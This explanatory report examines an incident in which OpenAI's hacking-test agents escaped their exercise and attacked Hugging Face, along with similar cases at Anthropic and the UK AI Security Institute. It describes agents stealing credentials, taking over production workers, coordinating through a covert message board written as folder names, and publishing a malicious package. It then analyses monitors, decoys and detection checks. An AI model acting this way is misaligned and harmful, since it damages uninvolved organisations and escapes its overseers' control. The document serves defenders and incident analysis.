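The agents stole credentials, took over machines and copied private data. A detector that sorts activity into malicious and benign by purpose can't classify this well, because the intrusion was real but there was no enemy behind it. Hugging Face had to rebuild the same machines and replace the same passwords regardless of the agents' purpose.

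The agents' purpose was also hard to observe. Hugging Face could see only their actions, and although OpenAI could read their reasoning, it gave mixed evidence of purpose. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they thought it would help their "peers" cheat.

Whether the agents stayed within their authorised scope is a clearer test of misuse. OpenAI had permitted attacks on the targets it assigned in ExploitGym, but not on its package store or on another company. Hugging Face had permitted nothing, so it could treat every command the agents ran on its workers as unauthorised without knowing who had sent it. Rules of engagement for human testers likewise limit which servers they may attack.

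A list of permitted destinations isn't enough to define the scope. In May, OpenAI gave one training run access to the internet, and an agent searched Hugging Face's website for a missing file. That visit was presumably allowed, but the agent then used a publicly exposed login token that it had no right to use. A scope check based only on the website's name would have missed the misuse of the token.

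Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why the US government isn't charging OpenAI under its computer-misuse law. He compares the case with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped the lab. Intent may matter a great deal to a prosecutor, but it matters much less to a defender deciding whether to disconnect a machine that is copying passwords.

### When agents act together

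OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, so any communication between them was a sign of trouble. Within a few hours of the first post on the main board, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages. The total reached 70,000 in about five days, or roughly 14,000 a day.

The agents wrote many of the messages as names of new folders in the package store. People and programs mostly use such a store to download software, so a defender could have found the message board by counting new folders. The defender wouldn't have needed to understand the messages, which were full of abbreviations the agents had invented.

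OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and gives them a tool for it, so communication between agents isn't suspicious by itself. The useful signal was that agents on unrelated exercises were communicating outside that tool.

Coordination also changes what one alert means. Suppose each of 1,000 isolated agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. There is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but the defender should usually face only one or two escaped agents. If the successful agent can post its method where the others will read it, there could soon be hundreds. Something like this happened at Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. If an alert shows one agent doing this, the defender should therefore pause every agent that can reach the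 same board.

An agent's task was another clue to whether it would cause trouble. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. That made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). Testers could remove unsolved tasks, or at least watch the agents working on them more closely.

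### Similar incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, at least three months before the disclosure.

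Anthropic had misconfigured its tests, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws to get out. This makes little difference to the affected organisation. One Anthropic model also published a malicious package on the PyPI index, and the package ran on 15 systems. A tester could forbid all publication to public indexes, because it can't know who will download a package.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, separately reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). SmarterX also mentions these actions. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the institute as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion.

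The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been spread at random, about 18 runs would have contained at least one, so an agent that strayed once was apparently more likely to do so again. Stopping each run at its first unsanctioned action would have cut the total from 19 to 10. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but it would not prevent the first action, and at Hugging Face the first command on a production worker was already a serious breach.

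These cases don't show how often agents go out of scope in ordinary use, because tests like OpenAI's deliberately remove safeguards and the companies choose which incidents to disclose. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst ones.

### What the companies changed

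Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response in July. The company also tightened the rules for what can run on its clusters and, according to noze, stopped workers from reaching an internal service that hands out cloud credentials.

OpenAI stopped using the research model on 25 July. In its August report, it promised to put high-risk code inside virtual machines, with two independent layers of network restrictions around them. Such code is no longer allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly through another service. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent accesses them. These should cause few false alarms, since no exercise requires an agent to open them.

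In its biggest change to monitoring, OpenAI now wants to read the reasoning and actions of every model with access to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying. If staff can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity.

An hour would probably have been fast enough at Hugging Face, since about eleven and a half hours passed between the first stolen file and the first command on a production worker. But the rule could disrupt researchers' work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these experiments, so even one false alarm per 1,000 agents would mean dozens of alarms. Staff under pressure to keep research moving might start dismissing them, as they did with the scan in June.

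OpenAI also tested whether clearer instructions would help. In early experiments, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the exercise fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions of OpenAI's public products. This precaution takes little effort, but a tester who wants to measure a model's full abilities may worry that it also lowers the score.

Notification has changed the least. OpenAI's new incident plan will specify who decides when to inform affected outsiders "where appropriate". The report gives no deadline for informing them and no contact for victims to call.

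### What a host can check for itself

Hugging Face had to defend itself without knowing that OpenAI was running a test, and the next host may be in the same position. The table lists some checks that don't depend on knowing who the agent is. The results are inferred from the published accounts, and nobody has tried these checks on the July data.

| Check | What it could have shown in July | Honest use it could disrupt |
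|---|---|---|
| Limits on each worker and account | A worker fetching one file every five seconds | Large automated jobs |
| Permitted destinations | Workers contacting public relays and file-sharing sites | Datasets that load files from other websites |
| Similar actions from many sources | Waves of near-identical malicious datasets | A class of students following one tutorial |
| Search for the host's own passwords in public uploads | Production credentials in public datasets | Almost none |

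Limits on each worker are the easiest to set, because a worker has a narrow job. Limits on user accounts are less reliable, since hundreds of agents can stay under a limit that a single legitimate research project would exceed.

A list of permitted destinations needs to cover more than websites. According to noze, Hugging Face already restricted which web addresses a dataset could load from, but the restriction didn't apply to files on the worker's own disk. The agents got their first secrets through that gap.

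To detect many agents acting together, a host can look for a rare action that suddenly becomes common. Suppose two accounts a day normally upload a dataset that tries to read the server's own files, which is an average of 0.5 in any six-hour period. If the accounts act independently, an alarm set at five or more per period should go off by chance only about once in four years. A mistake in a popular tutorial could still set off the alarm, because the people following the tutorial aren't acting independently.

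Counting accounts would have underestimated the size of the July attack. The agents shared 14 stolen user credentials, so hundreds of them could have looked like a few customers. Comparing the uploaded files would have worked better, because hundreds of agents started uploading malicious datasets after one of them posted a working example, and copies of that example probably looked alike.

The outside vendor behind the SC Media article says its monitoring found two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen files over about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. It retrieved 510 files. A host can search the public uploads on its own platform at least as easily, and it knows which passwords to look for.

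None of these checks identifies the tester, so a host also needs someone to call. An AI company that tests hacking agents could publish a phone number that staff answer at weekends and the internet addresses its tests use. An agent that escapes through a relay will arrive from a different address, and in that case the host could send the company a cryptographic hash of each stolen credential. The company could search its test records for a match without receiving any working credentials. A match on 16 July would have identified OpenAI's agents four days earlier.
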